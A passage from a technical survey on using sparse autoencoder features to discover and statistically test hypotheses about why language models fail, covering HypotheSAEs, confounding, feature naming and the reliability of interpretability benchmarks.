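The other 75% may have missed the cut because the sample was small or because another feature carries the same information, so Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that they are noise or spurious correlations. The method also needs more texts than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 features and never tested many rare ones. The guarantee assumes that the distribution of the features is known, and the normal distribution behind these decoys is a poor fit for columns that are mostly zeros. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also combines hypotheses from SAE features with new methods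 for testing very many of them at once.

Splitting the data is simpler. The analyst searches one half using any score, picks 20 features, and tests only those on the held-out half, at a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The threshold doesn't need to account for the thousands of features rejected in the first half, because the second half played no part in the choice. The held-out half also corrects the estimated size of the effect. Chance usually inflates the gaps of features picked in a search, so those gaps tend to be smaller on new data.

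In the example, feature A would be active on about 200 of 5,000 held-out prompts, and the model would fail on about 60 of these, compared with 20 expected by chance. Feature B would be active on two or three prompts. B would pass if the model failed on three out of three, but not if it failed on two out of two, which happens by chance one time in a hundred.

Related texts must stay on the same side of the split. Movva and colleagues found that the same headlines appeared in several experiments in one of their datasets, so they made sure that no headline appeared on both sides. They also kept all the pieces of a speech together. Prompts written from one template, or turns from one conversation, must be kept together too.

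### HypotheSAEs

Movva and colleagues call their procedure HypotheSAEs. It combines L1 selection with a held-out test in three steps:

1. Train a small SAE on the embeddings of the texts under study.
2. Fit an L1-regularised regression of the outcome on all features, adjusting $\lambda$ until exactly $H$ features have nonzero weights.
3. Ask a language model (GPT-4o) to name each of these features by comparing texts on which it is strongly and weakly active. Each name is a hypothesis.

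A cheaper judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then marks which held-out texts have each named property. The final test therefore evaluates the feature's name rather than the feature itself, though Movva and colleagues prove that a sufficiently faithful name keeps most of the feature's separation score.

A larger SAE can produce more specific hypotheses because it splits broad features into narrower ones. The researchers chose the size, between 32 and 4,096 features, that best predicted the outcome on validation data. For headlines, they got better results by pooling features from two SAEs, one with 256 features and one with 32.

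They compared the method with three others. BERTopic groups the dense embeddings of the texts into topics, and here an L1 regression chose the topics that best predicted the outcome. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome from embeddings, uses a language model to describe the network's units, and keeps the descriptions that improve the prediction. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to generate hypotheses from labelled examples, then to generate new ones from the examples that the current hypotheses get wrong.

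Movva and colleagues ran some tests with a known answer. They took 11,979 Wikipedia articles and gave the label 1 to every article in the five most common narrow topics, such as episodes of *The Simpsons* or Atlantic tropical cyclones. The methods received the labels but not the topics, which they had to identify. A harder version used 15 topics, and another used bills from the US Congress. Of the paper's tests, these most resemble a search for causes of failure, because several unrelated hidden properties produce the same label, and between 15% and 35% of the texts have that label. They are still easier than finding the causes of real failures, because every text on a hidden topic has the label, whereas a model seldom fails on every prompt with a given property.

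For the real data there was no known answer, so the researchers counted hypotheses that held up. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the test put all 20 into one regression on held-out texts and counted those with a significant weight at the threshold of 0.0025. A hypothesis that only repeats another tends to lose its significance in such a regression. The datasets were:

- pairs of headlines for the same article on the website Upworthy, which had shown them to readers at random (which one got more clicks?)
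- restaurant reviews from Yelp (how many stars?)
- speeches in the US Congress from 2005 to 2007 (Republican or Democrat?)

| | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the hidden topics, 5 Wikipedia topics (1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Same, 15 Wikipedia topics | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same, 5 topics of bills | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
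| Significant hypotheses out of 20, headlines | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Same, reviews | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Same, speeches | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Significant out of 60 | 45 | 23 | 24 | 20 |
| Time on the speeches | 18 min | 3 min | 15 h | 10 h |
| Cost on the speeches | $1.29 | $0.19 | $69.92 | $11.02 |

The costs use prices from January 2025. NLParam and HypoGeniC check every hypothesis against every training text, so they ran on at most 20,000 texts, while HypotheSAEs learned from 114,000 speech excerpts. On all 200,000 reviews, either one would have cost more than $500 and taken 78 hours. Much of HypotheSAEs' cost comes from generating and checking three candidate names per feature. A version that generated one name per feature and didn't check it cost $0.15 and still produced 14 significant hypotheses on the speeches.

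On the planted topics, HypotheSAEs has a large lead over the two methods that rely more on language models. BERTopic does much better than those two methods. It nearly matches HypotheSAEs on the bills and finds two thirds as many significant hypotheses on the speeches, at about a seventh of the cost. On the headlines, however, it finds only 1 significant hypothesis, while HypotheSAEs finds 15. Two headlines for the same article share a topic, so grouping texts by topic can't tell them apart. This method has a similar limitation for an analyst whose model fails on certain phrasings rather than certain topics.

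The count of 45 slightly overstates the method's success, because a significant hypothesis may not be very useful. "Discusses economic growth or growth rates" was significant on the speeches despite a separation score of 0.01. Six of the 15 significant hypotheses on the reviews are about staff or service, in slightly different words.

Movva and colleagues also compared their findings with earlier research on the same data. For the speeches, they used 300 phrases that a classic study had found typical of one party. A regression on the phrases alone reached an AUC of 0.61. (AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) They then used HypotheSAEs to generate 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Adding these to the regression raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant after controlling for the phrases.

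They also measured where predictive power was lost between the embeddings and the final hypotheses. On the headlines, the biggest loss came from the SAE, which lowered the AUC by 0.08 compared with the raw embeddings. A larger SAE didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it. On the reviews, the loss came from replacing feature activations with written descriptions. On the speeches, the only loss came from keeping 20 of the 4,096 features, so some of the discarded features were also predictive. Anyone who uses the method on failures can run the same check. If the embeddings barely predict the failures, the search is unlikely to find much, whichever score ranks the features.

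The outcomes in these experiments were clicks, star ratings and party membership, not model failures. The same procedure can be applied to failure labels, but the results may not carry over in full. There were hundreds of thousands of reviews and speeches, while a team with an evaluation set may have 5,000 prompts and 600 failures, some of them wrongly labelled. The headline dataset is the closest in size, with 8,800 training pairs, and all 20 hypotheses together reached an AUC of only 0.69 on it.

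### Features that stand in for something else

Testing a feature on held-out data guards against chance correlations but not against confounding. A feature can correlate with failure in every new sample because it also correlates with something else that causes failure, such as the length, topic or difficulty of the prompt.

Suppose a model does badly on long prompts, long prompts usually include a worked example, and the worked example helps. The counts for 2,000 invented prompts, half of them long, might be as follows.

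| | With a worked example | Without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts | 240 of 800 fail (30%) | 80 of 200 fail (40%) | −10 points |
| Short prompts | 10 of 200 fail (5%) | 80 of 800 fail (10%) | −5 points |
| All prompts | 250 of 1,000 fail (25%) | 160 of 1,000 fail (16%) | +9 points |

The feature for worked examples is associated with fewer failures among long prompts and among short prompts, but its separation score over all prompts is +9 points, which would make it look like a cause of failure. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Removing the examples because of the overall score would make the model worse.

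The results on the speeches suggest confounding. HypotheSAEs' strongest marker of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", with a separation score of 0.30. That is procedural language, and Republicans then held the majority and ran the chamber. The hypothesis held up on new speeches, but it has little to do with what Republicans believe.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, regressed a model's output on single features, both over all the prompts for a task and within groups of prompts that shared the same answer and length in tokens. In the median case, differences between the groups accounted for most of the coefficient from the pooled prompts, so a score from pooled prompts would mainly have reflected differences in answer and length.

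They also show that a high score is a poor guide to the effect of switching the feature off inside the model. For the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked one raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after the fact. Across four models, predictions from the regressions got the direction of such changes right in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to repair a model by editing its features, but less so for someone who only uses them to tag inputs.

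### Comparing like with like

The standard remedy for confounding is to compare prompts only with others of the same length, topic or difficulty. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) adds this to step 2 of HypotheSAEs and leaves the SAE and the naming step unchanged. The researcher specifies the background variables, or covariates, that define the comparison groups.

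One of their two methods, demeaning, subtracts the group's average from each prompt's feature value and failure label, then runs the L1 regression on what is left. In the worked-example table, a long prompt that fails gets a label of 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, because 32% of all long prompts fail. This removes the effect of long prompts failing more often, and the estimated effect of a worked example is −7.5 points, halfway between the two group differences. Xu and colleagues also give prompts from small groups more weight, so that a large group can't dominate the regression.

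Demeaning assumes that a feature's effect has the same direction in every group. Suppose a request for code raises the failure rate by 20 points in one language and lowers it by 20 in another. The average effect could be zero, with or without demeaning. The other method adds an interaction column for each pair of a feature and a covariate, such as "asks for code, and is in Polish", so that the regression can select those too. But with 1,000 features and five covariates, this adds 5,000 columns, most of them nearly all zeros.

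Xu and colleagues tested both by planting differences between two collections of bill summaries. They had a language model grade how well each hypothesis matched a planted difference (1 for the same, 0.5 for related, 0 for unrelated) and averaged the grades over ten runs.

| Method of selecting features | Planted difference in topics that are half as common as the rest | Difference that reverses over time |
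|---|---|---|
| L1 regression, no covariates | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Separation score, no covariates | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Demeaning with reweighting | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Interactions | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Names written from random texts | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Names written from the correct texts | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Each method works in the situation Xu and colleagues designed it for and doesn't help in the other. When the important topics were scarce, selection without covariates did no better than names written from random texts, while demeaning came close to the ceiling. The table is also one of the few direct comparisons of L1 regression and the separation score on the same features, and neither was clearly better. Giving a language model the covariates along with sample texts did not help, and the model's hypotheses scored below those from random texts in the scarce-topic test.

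There is little evidence from real data. Four experts, two for each of two datasets, rated how helpful they found the hypotheses that only one of the methods had produced. Those from demeaning with reweighting scored 3.1 out of 5 and those from the plain regression scored 2.5, but the comparison covered only five hypotheses per method. One dataset contained transcripts of mathematics lessons, labelled by how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. There, the plain regression found management language that enforces compliance, and demeaning found teachers asking pupils to explain concepts to one another.

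Difficulty is a tricky covariate to control for. If it is measured from the failing model's own results, controlling for it removes the differences that the search should explain. Other models' failure rate is a better measure, but controlling for it can still hide a real cause. For example, if negations make questions hard for every model, comparing equally hard questions will understate the effect of negations. Length and topic are safer covariates, and running the search with and without these controls shows which hypotheses depend on them.

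Another way to control for topic is to pair inputs that share a topic and subtract one feature vector from the other, which doesn't require naming the topic. Movva and colleagues could do this because both headlines in each of their pairs belong to the same article. An analyst could do the same with two wordings of one question, where the model answers one correctly and the other wrongly.

An analyst who doesn't know which covariates matter might use an SAE to find them. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) trains an SAE on all the texts, uses an L1 regression and statistical tests to pick the few features associated with the property under study, and adjusts for those. In simulations with known effects and binary confounders, this recovered the effects more accurately than the alternatives. The method can't adjust for anything missing from the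 SAE's dictionary.

### Searching without failure labels

All of this needs a failure label, and sometimes there is none, or the labels only cover failures that somebody expected. Jiang and colleagues look instead for pairs of features that occur together more often than they should. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the shares of texts with features $i$ and $j$, and $P(i,j)$ is the share with both, then

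$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 0 when two features are independent and 1 when they only occur together. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian and 20 contain emojis, including all 10 Croatian texts. We would expect 0.2 texts to have both features by chance, but 10 do. The NPMI is $\ln 50 / \ln 100$, or about 0.85.

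Most pairs with a high NPMI are obvious, like "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only pairs whose names have dissimilar dense embeddings. They also drop pairs that mostly fire on the same token, since these are often two poor names for the same thing. The remaining pairs may reflect quirks of the data. For studying failures, the useful pairs link a prompt feature to a response feature. In the Tulu 3 data, for example, mathematics prompts tended to occur with the word "hope" in the response.

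One test of the search mixed 10 texts with a planted pattern into 990 ordinary ones from the Pile, a large collection of English text. The planted texts were Croatian text full of emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative views on economics in an academic style. The economics texts contained two patterns, the academic style and the conservative slant. The SAE search recovered all the patterns. A language model that read the same texts and listed up to ten correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the texts were reshuffled.

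They repeated the test with 10,000 texts. The SAE search again found the patterns when planted texts made up 0.1% to 1% of the collection. The language model processed the collection in ten batches of 1,000, and the table gives the number of batches in which it detected each pattern.

| Planted pattern | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
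| Economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative slant | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At 0.2%, a batch holds about two planted texts, so it is unsurprising that the model missed them. The SAE search has an advantage because it counts over the whole collection at once. But Jiang and colleagues knew which patterns to look for and used keywords to pick out the matching pairs. An analyst who doesn't know the answer has to read through the candidates, which Jiang and colleagues concede takes some manual effort. The language model was also a cheap one from 2025, and a current one might do better.

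On real data, they searched 5,000 internet comments and 5,000 texts from the Pile for pairs of properties that occur together, and had a judge model check the results. The judge generally confirmed pairs from the SAE more often than pairs from a language model or a classical topic model. In the comments, features for offensive language occurred with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, features for questions and answers occurred with features for software, because much of the Pile comes from the forum Stack Exchange.

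The multiple-comparisons problem is far worse here than with labels, since 65,536 features make about 2.1 billion pairs. Like the separation score, NPMI is unreliable for rare features. If two features are each active on only one text, and it is the same text, their NPMI is exactly 1. Long texts also produce more pairs because they have more active features. Setting a minimum count, splitting the data and comparing texts of similar length all help, as they do for scores that use a failure label. Even then, the search only finds unusual responses, and the analyst still has to decide which of them are failures.

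## Naming the features and checking the names

A ranked feature is only a column number with a score. Feature A is active on 400 of 10,000 prompts, and the model fails on 30% of those and on 9% of the rest. Nobody can write a new test prompt from a column number or judge whether the pattern makes sense, so someone has to describe what the feature responds to. That description can be wrong even when the score is reliable. Suppose that feature A responds to dates with the month before the day, as Americans write them.

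### How a language model writes a name

A dictionary has too many features for people to name by hand. Jiang and colleagues give a language model ten texts on which a feature is active and ten on which it is inactive. They mark every token that activates the feature. They also instruct the model to look at the words before the marked ones, because a token's activations contain information about its context. The model then returns the most specific property it can find that the active texts have and the inactive ones lack.

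Movva and colleagues encode each text as a whole, so they have no single tokens to mark. They show GPT-4o twenty texts, each cut off at 256 words. Ten come from the top tenth of the feature's positive activations and ten from the bottom tenth, so the feature is weakly active even on the contrast texts. This makes the contrast harder than one with random prompts. For example, a prompt with a European date differs from one with an American date mainly in the date format, while a random prompt would differ in many other ways.

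The choice of texts also determines how broad the name is. On the small Wikipedia collection, sampling from the top tenth gave names that were too narrow, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that is active on European leaders in general. Movva and colleagues therefore used the top fifth there, and the top half for the bills. How broad a name should be is partly the analyst's decision.

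They tested other variations on 100 features from the restaurant reviews, scoring each name between 0 and 1 by how well it matched the feature. Using ten example texts instead of twenty lowered the average score by 0.03, and using fifty didn't raise it. Putting the texts in a single list sorted by activation, instead of two separate groups, lowered the average by 0.06. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't help, though newer models may well do better at this.

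### Choosing among several candidates

Repeating the procedure gives a different name each time, because the example texts and the model's wording vary. An analyst can therefore generate several names and keep the best. A judge model, given only the name, marks which new texts fit it, and the analyst compares these marks with the feature's activations. Here are invented results for feature A on 100 active and 100 inactive prompts.

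| Candidate name | Active prompts that fit | Inactive prompts that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions a date | 98 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| gives a date with the month before the day | 90 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| asks about a deadline | 35 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Precision is how often the feature is active on prompts that fit the name. Recall is how often the name fits prompts on which the feature is active. A name that is too broad has low precision, and a name that is too narrow has low recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Here the analyst would keep the name about the order of month and day.

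Movva and colleagues tested whether F1 is a good guide for choosing a feature's name. They took the 20 features that best predicted the star ratings of restaurant reviews and generated ten names for each. For each name, the judge model labeled 100 reviews that activated the feature strongly and 100 that activated it weakly. Across features, the median F1 was 0.79 for the best name and 0.53 for the worst. They then applied both sets of names to 10,000 held-out reviews. For 17 of the 20 features, the name with the higher F1 predicted the ratings better. Together, the best names explained 76% of the variance in ratings, and the worst explained 61%.

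The best name for one feature, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", explained 10% of the variance by itself. The worst name for the same feature, about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a complaint, explained 0.3% and had no significant link to the ratings. An analyst who had only the worst name would have discarded a real finding.

Comparing the best name with the worst exaggerates how much scoring helps, because a single attempt usually falls between them. Generating one candidate instead of three lowered the average F1 by 0.04, and generating five raised it by only 0.01. On the congressional speeches, single unchecked names did almost as well as the best of three. Scoring seems most useful for guarding against an occasional bad name.

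### How much of the feature's score a name keeps

The search ranks features, but the hypothesis is the name, so its own separation score is what counts. Movva and colleagues prove that a faithful name can't lose much. If $S$ is the separation score and the failure labels lie between 0 and 1, then

$$S(\text{name}) \;\ge\; S(\text{feature}) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\text{name doesn't fit}],\,\Pr[\text{feature inactive}])}$$

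The fidelity loss $\delta$ arises because the prompts that fit the name are not exactly the prompts on which the feature is active. The two groups should mostly overlap, and their failure rates can differ only because of prompts that are in one group but not the other. These make up a share of 1 − precision of the prompts that fit the name and 1 − recall of the active prompts. Since every label is between 0 and 1, the two failure rates differ by at most the larger of these shares. The failure rates of prompts that don't fit the name and prompts on which the feature is inactive can also differ, but for a rare feature this difference is small, and the denominator accounts for it.

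Feature A has a separation score of 0.208 and is inactive on 96% of prompts. If its name has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.90, the fidelity loss is 0.10/0.96, or about 0.104, so the name keeps a score of at least about 0.10. With a recall of 0.70, the loss is 0.30/0.96, or about 0.31, which exceeds the feature's score, so the bound does not guarantee the name a positive score.

The bound covers the worst case. A name with a recall of 0.70 misses 120 of the 400 active prompts, and the model also fails on 120 of the 400. If these were the same prompts, the name would miss every failure the feature caught. Usually, the model will fail about as often on the missed prompts as on the ones the name covers. The table shows both cases for feature A.

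| Precision | Recall | Guaranteed separation score | Score if naming errors are unrelated to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | none | 0.20 |
| 0.43 | 0.90 | none | 0.09 |

When a feature's name misses a third of the prompts that activate the feature, the prompts it does cover typically still fail at about the same high rate, though the name accounts for fewer of the failures. Low precision lowers the failure rate much more, because the name then also covers ordinary prompts, which fail less often.

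The best candidate name above has a precision of 0.43 on the full dataset, although it appeared to be 0.95 in the test. The name fitted 5 of the 100 inactive prompts in the test. At that rate, it would fit 480 of the 9,600 inactive prompts in the full dataset, more than the 360 active prompts that fit. For a true precision of 0.95, it could fit only about 19 of the 9,600. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts therefore overstates the precision of names for rare features. Movva and colleagues also compute F1 on equal groups, so it is good for choosing between candidates but is not the fidelity in their proposition. To estimate that fidelity, an analyst needs the judge's marks on a large random sample of the dataset.

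The effect of these 480 extra prompts on the score depends on why the feature is inactive on them. If the name is too loose and the judge accepts any date, the model fails on them at the usual 9% rate, and the name's score drops to 0.09. But if they contain American dates that the feature missed, the model probably fails on about 30% of them, as it does on the others. The name's score is then 0.22, slightly better than the feature's own.

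### Features that miss texts that fit their names

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this second kind of error happens. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it is active on texts similar to the ones that activate it, which is roughly the precision a perfect name would have.

They did not use names, because they could not have told a bad name from a bad feature. GPT-4.1-mini received 15 short excerpts that activate a feature and wrote ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those ten texts that activate it. When they added automatically generated names to the prompt in early trials, the new texts activated the features less often. They think some of the names were too general.

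They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. Two filters left 2,061, most of which had high sensitivity. But naming scores predicted sensitivity poorly. Of the 1,347 features with a naming score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

Some of the new texts had failed to activate their feature, so human raters checked whether those texts were poor examples of it. The raters compared the failed texts and real activating excerpts with other examples for the same feature, without knowing which was which. They judged 79% of the 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, nearly the same as the 83% for real excerpts. The features were therefore failing to activate on texts that should have activated them.

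The six percent figure for well-named features leaves out the features that the filters had removed, which were either too rare to supply 15 excerpts or stopped responding when the researchers shortened their texts. A search for causes of failure often depends on rare features.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether rare features stay active when an input is paraphrased. Their SAEs, trained on GPT-2, keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each input. They counted a feature as rare if it was active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. As they increased both the SAE's size and $k$, the chance that a rare feature stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 65% to 58.5%. For common features, it stayed above 95%.

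To find the cause, they trained SAEs with every combination of three sizes and three values of $k$.

| | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features (3,072, 6,144 or 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |
| Features kept, $k$ (32, 64 or 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |

Each figure is the average sensitivity of the rare features at that setting. Size made little difference, but a larger $k$ lowered sensitivity considerably, even though it improved the reconstruction. Rare features often score just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push them below it. The active features nearest the cutoff became inactive in 94% of cases, compared with under 1% for those farthest from it. Adding a training objective that keeps such features ranked above competing features raised sensitivity by 8.8 percentage points, but this helps only analysts who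 train their own SAE. Paraphrasing is also a harsh test for some features, such as feature A, which should switch off if a paraphrase turns "March 4" into "4 March".

The two studies disagree about which SAEs are safest. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from about 0.93 in SAEs with 65,000 features to about 0.86 in SAEs with a million, and rose slightly when more features were active per token. Huang and colleagues found that size had almost no effect and that having more active features was harmful. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of SAE and feature, as Tian and colleagues averaged over mostly common features. Neither result is a good basis for choosing an SAE yet.

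In a search for failures, an insensitive feature has the same effect as absorption. Both shrink the difference in failure rates, so a real cause may rank too low for anyone to name it.

### What a good naming score proves

Two common tests score how well a name fits its feature. In "detection", a judge model reads the name and picks out the texts that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", every text has marked tokens, but only some texts have the marks on the tokens that activate the feature, and the judge picks out those texts. Researchers often report the average score for a whole SAE, but a high average may not show that the dictionary is good enough to search.

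Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked how SAE features from a model that has learned nothing would score. They took Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made copies with random parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of the originals and the copies, then had Llama 3.1 70B name and score 100 features from each SAE.

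The fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, but the trained version scored clearly higher on the smallest. In a control that replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, scores were near chance. The test therefore detects something other than what the model has learned.

A network with random parameters still preserves information about which word it received, so an SAE can find features for single words, which are easy to name. Heap and colleagues found that the random models' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

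A feature for the word "Brazil" is a valid tag even if it comes from a random network, but a keyword search finds "Brazil" too. The reason to use an SAE is to find properties that no keyword captures, such as two requests in one question. A high average naming score doesn't show that the dictionary has features for such properties.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks. Five runs of the naming test on one fixed SAE gave an average score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so the score is repeatable, but it did not separate similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between variants clearly larger than expected from noise, and the naming score was not one of them.

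Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, to see which measures track real quality. The naming score could not be tested this way, because artificial features have no meaning in words. On two other measures, which test whether switching off selected features removes a concept, some SAEs scored worse the longer they trained, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using these measures. The most reliable measure was how well a few features could solve 113 classification tasks. Similarly, the best way for an analyst to choose between SAEs seems to be to test how well each SAE's feature vectors predict the failure labels on held-out data.

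A low naming score is also hard to interpret, because either the name or the feature could be bad. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has three language models each name all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, and gives each name three scores. People then sort a small number of features into five categories, and a classifier uses their decisions to sort the rest.

| Category | What has happened | What an analyst can do |
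|---|---|---|
| Well explained | the names match the active texts | use the name |
| Missed syntax | the names leave out a shared word form, such as an ending | write a new name |
| Missed context | the names leave out a shared topic or tone | write a new name |
| Noisy activation | the active texts have nothing in common | drop the feature |
| Incoherent splitting | two features divide one concept with no clear boundary | treat both as one tag |

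The last column is advice for a failure search and goes beyond the paper. Kim and colleagues treat agreement between the three naming models as a sign of reliability, but they also score the names because the models may share biases. If the judge recognises active texts but not the active tokens, the name probably captures the topic and misses something about the wording. An analyst with only 20 selected features can do all this by reading the texts.

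A good name also doesn't describe what a feature does inside the model, though tagging doesn't require that. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights to calculate which output words each feature promotes. In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of words, although that figure depends on a threshold they chose.

### Renaming the features and then dropping them

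The feature names supplied with a published SAE can mislead. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite chat responses in 13 tones and looked for the features that had become more common. For the "imaginative" tone, the top feature's name was about groups gathering to share stories. For "organized", it was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content. These names were misleading even though they came from chat data, the same kind of text as the responses.

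Jiang and colleagues therefore rename the top 200 features using texts from the datasets under study, which takes little work because the remaining 61,000 or so keep their old names. Another language model then merges the 200 into at most ten hypotheses, with instructions to ignore any feature whose name doesn't match its marked tokens. The researchers didn't measure how much renaming improved these hypotheses. In a separate test on document search, renaming all features helped most on datasets similar to the texts used to write the new names.

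When the two datasets are failing and passing prompts, a naming model that knows which prompts failed may rename a feature "confusing questions", which only restates the failure. The example prompts should include both failures and successes, without labels, and none should come from the held-out data.

Once a feature has a name, the analyst can compute the separation score from a judge model's marks on the held-out prompts instead of the feature's activations, as in HypotheSAEs. Any of the 480 prompts on which feature A was inactive then counts as having the property if the judge marks it. Missed texts, absorption and unstable features can still hide a cause during the search, but they can't distort this test. Anyone can also repeat the test without the SAE.

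The drawbacks are the number of judgements needed and the judge's mistakes. Testing 20 hypotheses on 5,000 held-out prompts takes 100,000 judgements if the judge handles each hypothesis-prompt pair separately. On the restaurant reviews, replacing the activations of the 20 selected features with the judge's marks lowered the explained variance by 6 percentage points. Movva and colleagues list three possible reasons: the names were imperfect, the judge applied them badly, or its yes-or-no marks lost information about degree.

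For a rare property, false alarms are the main danger, as the 480 extra prompts showed. Jiang and colleagues ask for descriptions specific enough that a judge couldn't accept a text without the property. It also helps to read fifty of the prompts the judge accepted and tighten the description if many don't fit. Some properties don't need a judge. For example, a few lines of code can find most dates written with the month before the day, using almost no compute and treating the same prompt the same way every time.

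## Where a model underperforms on benchmarks, feature by feature

Few of the experiments so far used a language model's own performance as the outcome, but two projects from 2025 did. Competency Gaps, a method from Bohacek and colleagues, breaks down the benchmark scores of five open models by feature. *BehaviorBox*, by Lindia Tjuatja and Graham Neubig, compares two models and looks for the kinds of text that one predicts worse than the other. Competency Gaps has the clearer failure label, but BehaviorBox controls better for how hard the text is.

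### An average score for each feature

Bohacek and colleagues run every benchmark question through the model and its SAE and average each feature's activation over the question's tokens. This gives a pooled value $s_{i,c}$ for question $i$ and feature $c$. The model's score on the question, $m_i$, lies between 0 and 1. On one benchmark, the feature's activation-weighted score is

$$\chi_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{i,c}}{\sum_i s_{i,c}}$$

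A feature's score is the model's average score on the benchmark, with each question weighted by how active the feature is on it. Suppose a date feature has pooled values of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on four questions and is inactive on the rest. If the model fails the first question and gets the other three right, the feature's score is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, while the unweighted average on those four questions is 0.75.

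The feature's final score is the unweighted average of $\chi_c$ over all benchmarks in which it is active at all, so a small benchmark counts as much as a large one. Bohacek and colleagues call a feature a "model gap" if its final score is close to zero (below 0.01).

Averaging a feature's activations over tokens keeps long questions from dominating, but a single mention then counts for far less in a long question than in a short one, as in the earlier pooling example.

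The formula also leaves out the questions on which the feature is inactive, so a low $\chi_c$ could mean that the model does badly on everything in that benchmark. The separation score, by contrast, compares the questions on which the feature is active with those on which it is inactive.

The main analysis covers Llama 3.1 8B, with a Goodfire SAE of 65,536 features, on ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Repeat analyses cover Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The SAE adds little computation to the benchmark runs, about as much as one extra model layer.

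### The weakest features

Llama performed best on features related to programming and helpfulness, such as looping through a sequence in code or expressing commitment to help. The features on which it performed worst included the following, grouped by the weakness that Bohacek and colleagues say they reveal.

| Claimed weakness | Low-scoring feature | How well the name fits |
|---|---|---|
| refusing and setting boundaries | politely rejecting inappropriate requests | well, but the benchmarks hardly test refusal |
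| time | cooking times in recipes | loosely |
| reasoning about letters | code that checks for palindromes | loosely, since the feature is about code |
| image manipulation | adjusting contrast in photo editing | poorly, since this Llama only handles text |
| arithmetic | the addition sign in calculations | well |
| appeals to intuition | deep, intuitive understanding | well, but few would call it a skill |

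The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, filter and group some of these long lists of features. They regard the match with weaknesses already described in the literature as validation, but this is weak support because they recognised the weaknesses after seeing the list. Among thousands of low-scoring features, a reader could probably find one related to almost any known weakness. A stronger check would be to write down the expected weak features first, then compare how many appear in the list with how many appear in equally long lists of features drawn at random.

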